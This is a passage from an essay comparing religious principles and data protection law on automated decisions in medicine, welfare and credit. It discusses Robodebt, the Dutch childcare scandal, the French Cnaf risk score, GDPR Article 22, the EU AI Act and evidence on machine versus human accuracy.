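The head of a large public hospital system has said he is ready, once the rules allow it, to let AI read some scans alone and to call in a doctor only when it finds something abnormal. An article in Health Progress raises the question of whether this would be appropriate in Catholic health care, but does not answer it. Under paragraph 74, the answer depends on whether telling a woman that her scan is clear counts as a decision about her treatment. It probably does, because she will go home without treatment as a result.

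### Patients who have no doctor

The most serious objection to paragraph 74 is that it protects people who have doctors while harming those who don't. Supporters of AI prescribing make this argument about rural areas in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), and Daly reports that Bill Gates makes it about the whole world. A rule meant to respect patients' dignity would fail to do so if it left some of them with no care at all.

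Utah's pilots are a weaker example than they first appear because two of them save time and money for people who already have a doctor. Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions that a human doctor has written. The state approved another pilot for psychiatric drugs, citing up to 500,000 residents without adequate behavioral care, but according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, patients must already be stable and have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. Nolla's pilot comes closer to helping people without a doctor, but it treats mild acne, which is not most of these people's main worry.

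The case for using an algorithm is much stronger in a village where someone has pneumonia, the nearest clinic is a day away, and a program on a phone could identify the illness and release an antibiotic. Jewish law clearly supports using the program, because saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. Muslim jurists have the maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible. Nevins reports an argument, which he credits to the scholar Yoni Brafman, that using autonomous systems might be required if they came to act with greater moral consistency than people.

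The Vatican departments provide no such exception, but their reason for the rule leaves room for one. The reason concerns what professionals owe to patients in their care, and the woman in the village is in nobody's care, so no doctor is handing over a decision about her. Given the departments' hopes for AI in isolated places, it is reasonable to conclude that paragraph 74 forbids withholding an available doctor's judgment but does not forbid using a machine to help patients who have no doctor.

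This reading has a drawback, because governments partly decide where there are doctors. A health ministry that can send a program to a poor district for almost nothing has less reason to send a physician, and the shortage that justified the program may then become permanent. In paragraph 76, the Vatican departments fear a "medicine for the rich" in which wealthy people get the best technology. The rich could also keep their doctors while the poor get the machines. The patient does nothing wrong by using the program, and neither does whoever sends it to her in an emergency. An official who could have paid for a doctor but still hasn't after ten years is much harder to defend.

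## Welfare decisions and the claims of the poor

The fear that the rich will keep their doctors while the poor get machines reflects the preferential option for the poor, the Catholic principle that people should judge social choices first by their effect on the poor and vulnerable. Latin American bishops developed it at meetings in 1968 and 1979, and John Paul II later made it part of papal teaching. Leo XIV restates it in paragraph 78 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, saying that social justice requires looking at people "starting with the most vulnerable."

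In paragraph 79 he says that injustice also comes from structures that produce inequality "almost automatically." He is writing there about economies and cultures, but in the next paragraph he turns to digital technology and objects to social groups being "penalized by opaque algorithms."

### Whom the errors fall on

Suppose a benefits office makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 claims. In 80 cases it pays people who do not qualify, and in 20 it refuses people who do. A new program makes 60 mistakes, but 50 are wrongful refusals. The program is more accurate, but it is probably worse under the preferential option for the poor, because 30 more families go without money they are owed.

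The program is probably worse, but not certainly, because the office makes 70 more wrongful payments, and that money could have gone to someone else in need. If the office's budget is fixed, those payments may mean smaller benefits for everyone who qualifies, and a Catholic would have to consider that too.

The preferential option for the poor is mainly about results, unlike the objections from standing and attention. Someone who relies on it alone cannot object to a machine that treats the poor better than caseworkers do.

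In paragraph 103, Leo XIV warns that an algorithm can give the exclusion of vulnerable people "a veneer of neutrality and objectivity," which makes the exclusion hard to challenge. The errors are then also hard to count, because if a family never contests a wrongful refusal, there is no record that the refusal was wrong.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. Employers also report wages to the tax office, which at the time held them as a yearly total. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the welfare department compared the two records and asked people to explain any difference. It looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. If someone could not produce old payslips or bank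 statements, the system divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

A woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, lose her job, and claim benefits from January to June. She would truthfully report no earnings and receive A$528 a fortnight, roughly the full rate for a single person in 2016. The system would divide A$26,000 by 26 and calculate earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work.

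Under the rules at the time, she would lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by A$522.60, so the system would calculate that she should have received only A$5.40 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she would seem to owe A$6,793.80, though she owed nothing.

Averaging worked for a man who earned A$200 every fortnight of the year, because his average income was also his actual income. It failed for people who moved in and out of casual work, many of whom had little money to begin with.

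*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a public inquiry, reports that the department raised about A$1.73 billion in false debts against some 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, during some periods, gave no phone number.

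The St Vincent de Paul Society, a Catholic charity, criticized the Robodebt scheme in a submission to a Senate inquiry in 2017. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government kept raising debts from income averages alone until November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" (quoted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

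Automation was partly to blame for Robodebt's errors, even though a clerk with a calculator would have got the same wrong answer. Staff had previously checked mismatches by hand, often by asking employers for payslips, which limited them to about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt the department sent roughly that many letters in a week. It could work so fast only because it had stopped doing the checks that would have exposed the mistake.

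### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit as a monthly advance, and the authorities settle the final amount after the year ends. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, and that the officials could not see why an application had scored high. The model also selected people on low incomes more often.

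The officials then applied a harsh, all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €11,000, leaving her to pay €1,000. If she could prove that she had paid only €800 of her share, the tax authority could demand the entire €11,000 back. It also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders and refused them an affordable repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

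Many families came under suspicion without the use of the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The team assumed that about 80 percent of the parents in such cases were at fault.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, each of whom is entitled to at least €30,000. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat, did as much as anyone in parliament to expose the scandal, but his party and a smaller Christian party belonged to the government that resigned.

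Officials handled the files and judges heard the appeals, yet they repeatedly refused these families, which is a problem for the view that a human decision-maker is enough. The preferential option for the poor gives a clearer reason to condemn what happened, because the people most often suspected were immigrants and people with low incomes, who could least afford to repay a year's benefit. In paragraph 81, Leo XIV calls the treatment of migrants a "litmus test" for social justice.

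### The French risk score

Cnaf, the French family benefits agency, pays 13.8 million households. It uses a program to estimate which of them are most likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 in a six-month period. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the version introduced in January 2026 uses up to 17 facts, such as income and whether a child over 19 lives at home, but not nationality, gender or address. An inspector sees the program's score and decides whether to open a check.

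The agency's own figures show how such a ranking can concentrate suspicion. Among lone parents, 31 percent of files contain a long-running overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all files, according to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). Inspectors start with the highest scores, where a check is most likely. Under the previous model, this real but moderate difference in error rates gave lone parents 49 percent of the top 1 percent of scores, though they accounted for 27 percent of the large, long-running overpayments.

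Cnaf replies that the program selects fewer than 1 percent of its checks. But most of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of records, which a family might never notice. Le Monde's *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (2023) reported that scores triggered nearly 70 percent of home visits, which are much harder on a family.

People can also raise their scores by correcting the agency's figures. Since March 2025, Cnaf has filled in claimants' income on the forms for two benefits, and claimants can change the figure if it is wrong. A household that lowers it by €150 on at least two forms is 2.9 times as likely to be in the group the program is looking for, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). Cnaf says that these corrections are rare and usually mistaken. But a woman whose employer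 overstated her wage still has to raise her score to get what she is owed, an example of the difficulty Leo describes in paragraph 103.

The program looks only for overpayments. Cnaf justifies this by saying that 90 percent of underpayments are eventually corrected, compared with 40 percent of overpayments. This makes sense if the aim is to recover money. But a family that gets its arrears in six months may already have missed a rent payment, and the 90 percent figure excludes people who qualify but never apply.

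Fifteen organizations challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on grounds of data protection and discrimination. Ten more joined them in January 2026 and they expected a hearing that spring, according to EDRi's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). France's official rights ombudsman had already told the court that the score was discriminatory. Jonniaux (2026) reports in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* that the national employment agency is testing a similar program, which sorts jobseekers' files by 26 criteria.

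No church, Jewish or Muslim charity is named among the 25 challengers. But one challenger, Romeurope, is a coalition concerned with people living in shantytowns, and its members include Secours Catholique (the French branch of Caritas) and La Cimade (a migrants' charity with Protestant roots). Both charities signed Romeurope's *Lettre ouverte à Gabriel Attal, Premier ministre* (2024), which asked the prime minister to make Cnaf stop using risk scores.

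Secours Catholique also has a seat on Cnaf's ethics committee. That would not have prevented it from suing, since the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a secular human rights group, has a seat and is suing. At the October 2025 meeting, the charities' representatives stressed that many errors happen because the forms are difficult to fill in, and that claimants need help with them.

Dropping the score would have drawbacks for the poor. The committee's working group concluded that the only way to ignore claimants' economic situation would be to choose files at random. Random checks would spread the burden fairly, but 82 of every 100 families checked would have no long-running overpayment. To find the same number of errors, inspectors would have to check more families who had done nothing wrong.

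### Help for people who do not ask

The preferential option can also be a reason to automate. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 51 that AI could help organizations "identify those in need." Many of these people never apply for help. French government statisticians estimated that about a third of the people entitled to the country's basic income support in 2018 did not claim it. Cnaf (2026) says it already uses its data to find people who may be missing out on benefits, including a wage supplement for low earners.

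Automatic enrollment removes the application altogether. In 2010 Louisiana began enrolling children in Medicaid if their families already received food aid. The state later required parents to tick a box first, and the Urban Institute found that monthly enrollment by this route then fell by 62 percent. Few of the parents who did not tick the box are likely to have decided against health coverage for their children.

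The Quran (2:273) speaks of poor people whom others take to be rich because they do not beg. Maimonides ranks giving to a poor person before he asks above giving after he asks, and ranks giving higher still when neither person knows who the other is. An automatic payment can spare people the shame of asking, which a caseworker usually cannot do. If some of the best charity happens without the giver and recipient meeting, it is harder to claim that every poor person is owed an official's attention.

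Officials' attention has often been unwelcome, too. In 1960 Louisiana removed about 23,000 children, most of them Black, from its welfare rolls under a rule against "unsuitable" homes, which mainly meant homes where the mother had a child outside marriage. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group and one of the challengers in the scoring case, reports that French police prompt several thousand benefit checks a year and need only say they suspect something. A former inspector told the group that inspectors note the license plates of cars outside a woman's home and ask the police who owns them, to find out whether she lives alone. These police referrals and inspections could continue even if a court abolished the risk score.

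### A machine that may grant but not refuse

One compromise, like the one suggested for parole, is to let a program approve claims but allow only a human being to refuse them. The preferential option does not strictly require this rule, and would favor letting the program refuse claims if it wrongly refused fewer poor families than caseworkers did. But wrongful refusals fall on people with little money and little chance of contesting them, while the cost of a wrongful grant is spread across all taxpayers. The rule is therefore a reasonable precaution where nobody knows how many eligible people a program turns away.

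The 2024 letter that Secours Catholique and La Cimade signed comes close to this rule. It asks for a ban on automatic decisions and automatic suspensions of benefits, but also recommends following recent French rules on "proactive" administration, under which offices use data to help people get what they are entitled to.

Jewish law has long treated requests for food and clothes differently. In the Talmud, Rav Judah says that charity officials should investigate a stranger who asks for clothes but should immediately feed one who asks for food. Maimonides adopts this view. The officials may feed some frauds, but investigating first would keep a hungry man waiting. A hadith similarly tells of a man who mistakenly gave alms to a thief, a prostitute and a rich man, and who learned that each gift might still do some good.

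Other religious rules fit less well. The Talmud requires three people to distribute money from a town's charity fund, because deciding how much each poor person should get is like judging a lawsuit. On that view, a generous award is as much a judgment as a refusal. A program could pay a fixed sum to everyone below a certain income, because that leaves little to judge, but it could not decide how many hours of care Tammy Dobbs needed. Francis's statement to the G7 conflicts with automatic grants just as it does with automatic parole.

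Arkansas's formula cut Dobbs's care by about half, but the state never refused her care. To cover her case, the asymmetric rule would have to treat any reduction as a refusal, and probably any award smaller than the claimant asked for. The rule also fails when there is a fixed amount to give out, because a program that awards an apartment to one family refuses it to the others.

The rule would not cover the French score, which helps inspectors decide whom to investigate but does not grant or refuse anything. The Dutch authorities would have complied with much of the rule, because officials made the refusals. Under an asymmetric rule, the human reviewer sees only the claims that the program did not approve, so she may assume from the start that something is wrong with them. An office could reduce this bias by mixing in some claims that the program would have approved, without telling her which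 they are.

To find people who never apply, a program needs data on their income, household and perhaps health, and an inspector can use the same records to look for fraud. In paragraph 80, Leo XIV warns against invasive surveillance of communities as well as opaque algorithms. A state could promise to use the data only to give people money, but families with an uncertain immigration status might sensibly doubt it.

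The most dangerous gap in the asymmetric rule is the recovery of benefits already paid. Dutch parents received their advances easily and lost them later, and the Australians pursued under Robodebt had received their benefits years before. If a program may grant a benefit quickly and officials may later take it back, a mistaken grant can do more harm than a prompt refusal, because the family will have spent the money. The rule protects the poor only if a person must also judge every demand for repayment, and if families who reported their circumstances honestly can keep what they were paid by mistake.

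## Religious principles and legal rights against automated decisions

For a family that gets a computer-generated demand for repayment, data protection law is usually more helpful than theology. France has restricted automated judgments about people since 1978, and every EU country now applies a version of its rule.

### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 Le Monde revealed a government plan, known as Safari, to link official files on French residents through a single identification number. Protests led to the data law of January 6, 1978. Article 2 of the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing decisions that involve appraising human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Government offices and companies could use a profile for such decisions, but not as the *only* basis. Article 3 gave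 people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

The French rule for courts is stricter than anything in the Vatican texts. Read literally, it stops a judge from relying on a personality profile even as one reason among several. Nearly all the religious authorities accept such help if a person then judges the case. The closest Vatican text is Canon 1586, which forbids church judges to build presumptions on loosely connected facts. But Article 2 covers only appraisals of conduct. It would not have helped Tammy Dobbs, because the Arkansas formula measured her disabilities, not her behavior.

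France has since renumbered and reworded the court rule but kept it. A ministerial reply of December 2019, reproduced in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), calls the rule the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice. The reply adds that software still gave wrong answers at least 20 percent of the time, too often for a decision aid. The ban does not mention accuracy, so it would still apply to more accurate software.

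The EU's data protection directive of 1995 spread the weaker French rule across Europe and left out the stricter one. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorized. In 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it and added an exception for people who explicitly consent.

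### Article 22, clause by clause

The first paragraph covers any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples of a similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU's data protection authorities read the paragraph as a ban, which companies must obey even if nobody complains. The authorities also hold that a decision still falls under the ban if its reviewer approves every score.

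The second paragraph permits such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the third, anyone relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. The fourth prohibits automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religious belief, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

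The exception for decisions authorized by law matters most in welfare. If Arkansas were in the EU, its legislature could have kept the formula that set Dobbs's hours by passing a law that authorized it and included suitable safeguards.

A separate EU directive governs the police and criminal courts. It also bans harmful decisions made solely by automated means, unless a law authorizes them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. A defendant cannot lift this ban by consenting.

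### Two rulings on credit

In a German case, a bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. If that had been correct, the applicant would have had no useful way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain and the bank did not know how the score worked. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

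De Cooman examines how the ruling affects several disputes among lawyers, including whether Article 22 is a right to object or a ban, and whether human control must be effective or can be nominal. The court called Article 22 a ban in principle. It also focused on what determined the outcome rather than on who formally made the decision, much as Francis did when he warned the G7 about judges who follow a program. The ruling does not fully settle how much reliance counts as strong.

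The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, would not explain the result properly. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in terms she could understand, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo adds that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

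This is close to Leo XIV's demand that somebody be able to justify a decision. But an agency can explain how its program reached a score without anyone having judged the applicant, so the ruling entitles her to an explanation but not to have a person judge her case.

Regulators have begun to enforce Article 22 with large penalties. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The authority's deputy chair said that a person should have reviewed these decisions first, and that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when they have major consequences. Religious leaders could make the same argument. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog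 fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber is contesting the fine.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes assessing people's credit, deciding whether they qualify for public benefits, hiring, and helping judges apply the law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Users must also tell the people affected that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about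 them.

Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when a human made the decision with the system's help. A man whose loan officer followed a score could therefore ask how the score affected the decision.

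None of these articles requires a human to make every high-risk decision. The act's preamble is firmer about courts, saying that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain a human activity. The Iranian scholars who oppose robot judges take nearly the same position. The preamble guides interpretation of the act but is not binding by itself.

### The rules in late 2026

People cannot yet rely on most of this. The oversight duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them in its Digital Omnibus package. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay has been law since July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Article 86 depends on the same list of uses, so it will probably have little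 effect before the end of 2027.

Article 22 has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing its right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when such decisions are allowed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' draft of May 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the wording of a right. Under that draft, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

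Barczentewicz is disappointed that this clarification appears only in the preamble and not in the article. From a religious point of view, the clarification is the most troubling part of the draft, because it means a machine may be allowed to judge a case even when a person could. A bank could use the contract exception even if its loan officers were available to make the decision.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that.

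Britain has already loosened its rule. Since February 5, 2026, Rijo explains, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed companies and agencies to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The stricter rule now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data.

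California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that apply from January 1, 2027. They cover tools that replace or substantially replace human judgment. A human reviewer counts as involved only if she can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Another California law, in force since 2025, is much closer to the religious principle. It lets health insurers use AI, including to approve treatment, but requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

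### One refused loan

Suppose a self-employed plumber in Lyon asks a bank for €8,000 to replace her van. On the application form, she ticks a box accepting an automated decision. A credit agency gives her a score of 58, and the bank's program, which refuses everyone below 60, rejects her application within a minute.

Article 22 applies because nobody at the bank looked at her application and the refusal affects her significantly. It also applies to the agency, because the bank relied on its score. Her tick lifts the ban on such decisions, provided she had a real choice, such as having a loan officer read the application instead. She can still ask for a human review and an explanation. She may learn that she lost points for moving twice in three years and would otherwise have passed. The loan officer then reads her accounts, sees that she moved for work, and either approves the loan or refuses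 it again. If he refuses, she has no further claim under Article 22, which entitles her to a review but not to a loan.

A religious critic would begin with the people who run the bank. Leo XIV lists credit among the decisions that are dangerous to delegate fully, though he does not forbid doing so. On the Protestant view, the director who set the cutoff at 60 will answer to God for everyone it excludes. Most Muslim jurists would object to the loan if it carries interest, whoever approved it.

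The Hebrew Bible required creditors to cancel debts every seventh year, so a loan made in the sixth year was likely to become a gift. Deuteronomy 15:9 warns lenders against refusing a poor neighbor because the seventh year is near. A lender who refuses for this reason is predicting that he won't be repaid, and he is probably right, but the verse calls his refusal a sin. It would be a sin whether he estimated the risk himself or bought a credit score from an agency.

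Article 22, by contrast, permits the loan officer to refuse the plumber on the agency's forecast as long as he has really considered her case. The bank can fairly reply that Deuteronomy is about interest-free loans to the poor, not about financing a van. The rabbis also found the rule hard to sustain. According to the Mishnah, Hillel saw that people had stopped lending as the seventh year approached, so he introduced a document that let creditors collect afterward. Still, a critic who cites Deuteronomy cares more about whether the plumber gets the loan than about who decides.

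### Law and religious principle compared

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Religious principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The organization that controls the data | The person who judges, and whoever appointed that person |
| Whether the affected person can waive it | Yes, by explicit consent, but she keeps the right to a human review | Sometimes in disputes over money; not if the duty is owed to God |
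| Which decisions it covers | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Varies by tradition; strongest for killing, medical treatment and courts |
| What counts as human involvement | Review by someone who considers the case and can change the result | Judging the case oneself and answering for the judgment |
| What remedy follows | Review, explanation, compensation and fines | Restitution and repentance; in church courts, a void sentence |

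The law makes organizations responsible for automated decisions because they have the money and choose the systems. A bank clerk who approves an algorithm's refusals without reading them usually hasn't personally broken the law. A religious writer would hold both the clerk and the bank's director responsible. The law has the advantage that a fine can make a bank hire more staff even if its director doesn't believe in a Last Judgment.

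A regulator has to judge human involvement from outside, using imperfect signs such as whether reviewers have authority, how long they spend on each file and how often they overrule the program. A duty owed to God does not have to be verifiable by anyone else, so it can require the loan officer to give the plumber his honest attention, but the plumber cannot enforce it.

The remedies also go to different people. Uber's fine goes to the Dutch state, and drivers who lost income must claim compensation separately and show harm. Maimonides requires a thief to return what he took before his repentance is complete, so on his view a fine paid to someone else would not be enough. But religious law offers little to a driver who lost three months' work to a correct decision that nobody had reviewed. If it condemned the failure to judge at all, it would treat it as a wrong by whoever should have judged,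 and it is not clear what the driver would be owed.

### What consent can lift

Explicit consent lifts the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not relieve a person of a duty owed to God. If a doctor lets a program choose a patient's treatment, the patient's consent may protect the hospital in court. The Vatican departments, however, say that doctors must never delegate such decisions, and they make no exception for patients who agree.

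Muslim jurists distinguish the rights of God from the rights of human beings. A creditor may forgive a debt, because the claim belongs to him, but he cannot excuse the debtor from prayer. Whether the plumber can waive judgment by a human therefore depends on who is owed it. If the bank owes her its attention, she can release it from that duty, just as she can tell a friend not to visit her in the hospital. If the loan officer owes God an honest use of the judgment entrusted to him, her consent does not release him.

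The two may differ less over her loan than this suggests. The Mishnah lets litigants in money disputes accept a judge who is otherwise unfit, and Islamic law lets a trustee hand over a deposit if its owner agrees. Both traditions could allow her to accept a program's decision about her €8,000 loan, though not on behalf of anyone else. The director would still have to answer for how he set the cutoff, which she never agreed to and probably never saw.

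Some legal duties also apply even when the person they protect agrees to waive them. The plumber cannot sign away her right to a human review under Article 22, a defendant cannot accept a fully automated decision where criminal law requires a human one, and a French litigant cannot agree to let a judge sentence him on a personality profile. The AI Act's oversight duties do not depend on the affected person's wishes either. The law therefore resembles the religious principle more when it protects how courts and other institutions work than when it treats human judgment as a benefit that each person may decline.

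### Whether churches shaped these laws

There is little sign that religious bodies had much influence on any of these rules. The French law of 1978 mentions churches only to let them keep computerized registers of their members. The GDPR similarly lets churches with their own data protection rules keep using them, which matters to German dioceses. The Catholic bishops' commission to the EU commented on plans for AI regulation in 2020, but the European Commission's white paper had already proposed human oversight.

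Religion more likely influenced these laws indirectly. The historian Samuel Moyn argues in *Christian Human Rights* (2015) that Christians, especially Catholics, did much to make human dignity a political ideal in the 1930s and 1940s, and European lawyers often cite dignity in defending Article 22. But France, a resolutely secular republic, wrote the strictest of these rules. Safari had frightened people because the state would know too much about them, and that fear did not depend on religious ideas about conscience.

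Leo XIV wants lawmakers to regulate technological power, but he says in paragraph 5 of his encyclical that regulation alone is not enough. He notes there that private companies, often richer than governments, now direct most innovation. That gives him a reason to welcome a rule like Article 22, which binds banks and ride-hailing firms as well as ministries.

### Should religious reasons make public law?

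Many liberals would object to a law that rested on any of these religious grounds. The American philosopher John Rawls argued that on fundamental political questions, citizens owe one another reasons that reasonable people of other faiths, or none, could accept. A law binds atheists as well as believers, so on this view its justification should not be that God requires it. Rawls later allowed believers to argue from religion in public, provided that they also offered shared reasons in due course.

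Much of the religious case passes his test. People who don't believe in God can also want someone to answer for a decision, and a chance to plead their case before losing a home or a job. They can worry that an agency that stops judging cases will lose the ability to do so. Trusteeship has a secular version in the rules that govern guardians and pension funds. American courts have accepted laws that have religious origins but serve a secular purpose. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws that had begun as religious rules, because by then they served to give everyone the same day of rest.

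Someone who doubts that God grants authority at all has no reason to accept the Southern Baptists' claim that God has granted governing authority only to human beings. A secular version might say that citizens can authorize only officials whom they can vote out or dismiss, but a parliament can stop using a program more easily than it can dismiss a judge. An atheist can accept the argument that a machine has no conscience, but she would need a further reason to think that a decision made without one wrongs her.

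Religious critics of Rawls, such as the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, reply that his test treats believers unfairly. Someone who thinks her faith should govern her whole life cannot easily set it aside when she votes. Rawls's test also applies to secular philosophies such as utilitarianism, but people spot religious reasons easily and often miss the philosophy behind a secular argument, so believers bear more of the burden. Martin Luther King Jr. quoted Augustine and Aquinas against segregation, and few people think he should have left them out. Rawls did not object to King's religious arguments, because King also gave reasons that anyone could accept. On automated decisions, the dispute makes little practical difference as long as believers and secular lawyers support the same rule, as when a Muslim votes for a right to human review because of amanah and a lawyer votes for it because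 of due process.

Religious principles and legal rights diverge over a ban on automated decisions that applies even when the person consents to one. A plumber applying for a loan might prefer that a program decide, because the last loan officer she met assumed that a woman could not be a plumber. If she does not believe in God, a duty to God gives her no reason to accept the loan officer's judgment instead. There may be a secular reason for the ban: if banks can make every borrower consent, they will soon dismiss their loan officers, and people who want a human to decide will no longer find one. But that depends on how banks behave, and a law requiring them to keep enough loan officers for the borrowers who ask would protect those people without taking away the plumber's choice.

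## Whether the objections hold when the machine judges better

The plumber who would rather have a program than another prejudiced loan officer has a point that applies well beyond loans. If a machine wrongs fewer people than officials do, a rule that keeps the officials in charge has victims. The argument has four steps:

1. Wrongful decisions about parole, treatment or benefits cost people their liberty, health or income.
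2. For some kinds of decision, a machine makes fewer wrongful decisions than the people who would otherwise decide.
3. Requiring a person to decide those cases therefore harms people whom the machine would have spared.
4. Anyone who imposes that harm needs a reason for it, and the risk of machine error cannot be the reason, because people make more errors.

This shows that someone who insists on a human decision-maker needs a reason other than error, and that the reason has to justify the harm, but it does not prove that machines should decide.

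### Where machines already do better

Driving offers the clearest evidence, because people agree on what counts as a bad result. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates for people driving in the same areas. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 percent. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the road safety institute IIHS, puts the reduction at 81 percent over about 50 million earlier miles. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had slightly more crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did.

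*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult published medical cases into exercises in which a doctor or a program had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's system was right about 80 percent of the time, while 21 practicing doctors averaged 20 percent. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, so the gap is larger than it would be in a hospital.

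An earlier experiment is more awkward for the religious authorities, who nearly all recommend that a person decide with a machine's help. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who could not scored 74 percent, but the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. If doctors often set aside good advice, decision support also leaves some patients without a correct diagnosis that the model alone would have made.

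Legal judgment is harder to score. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. In another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, some judges made errors but the AI models made none, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner.

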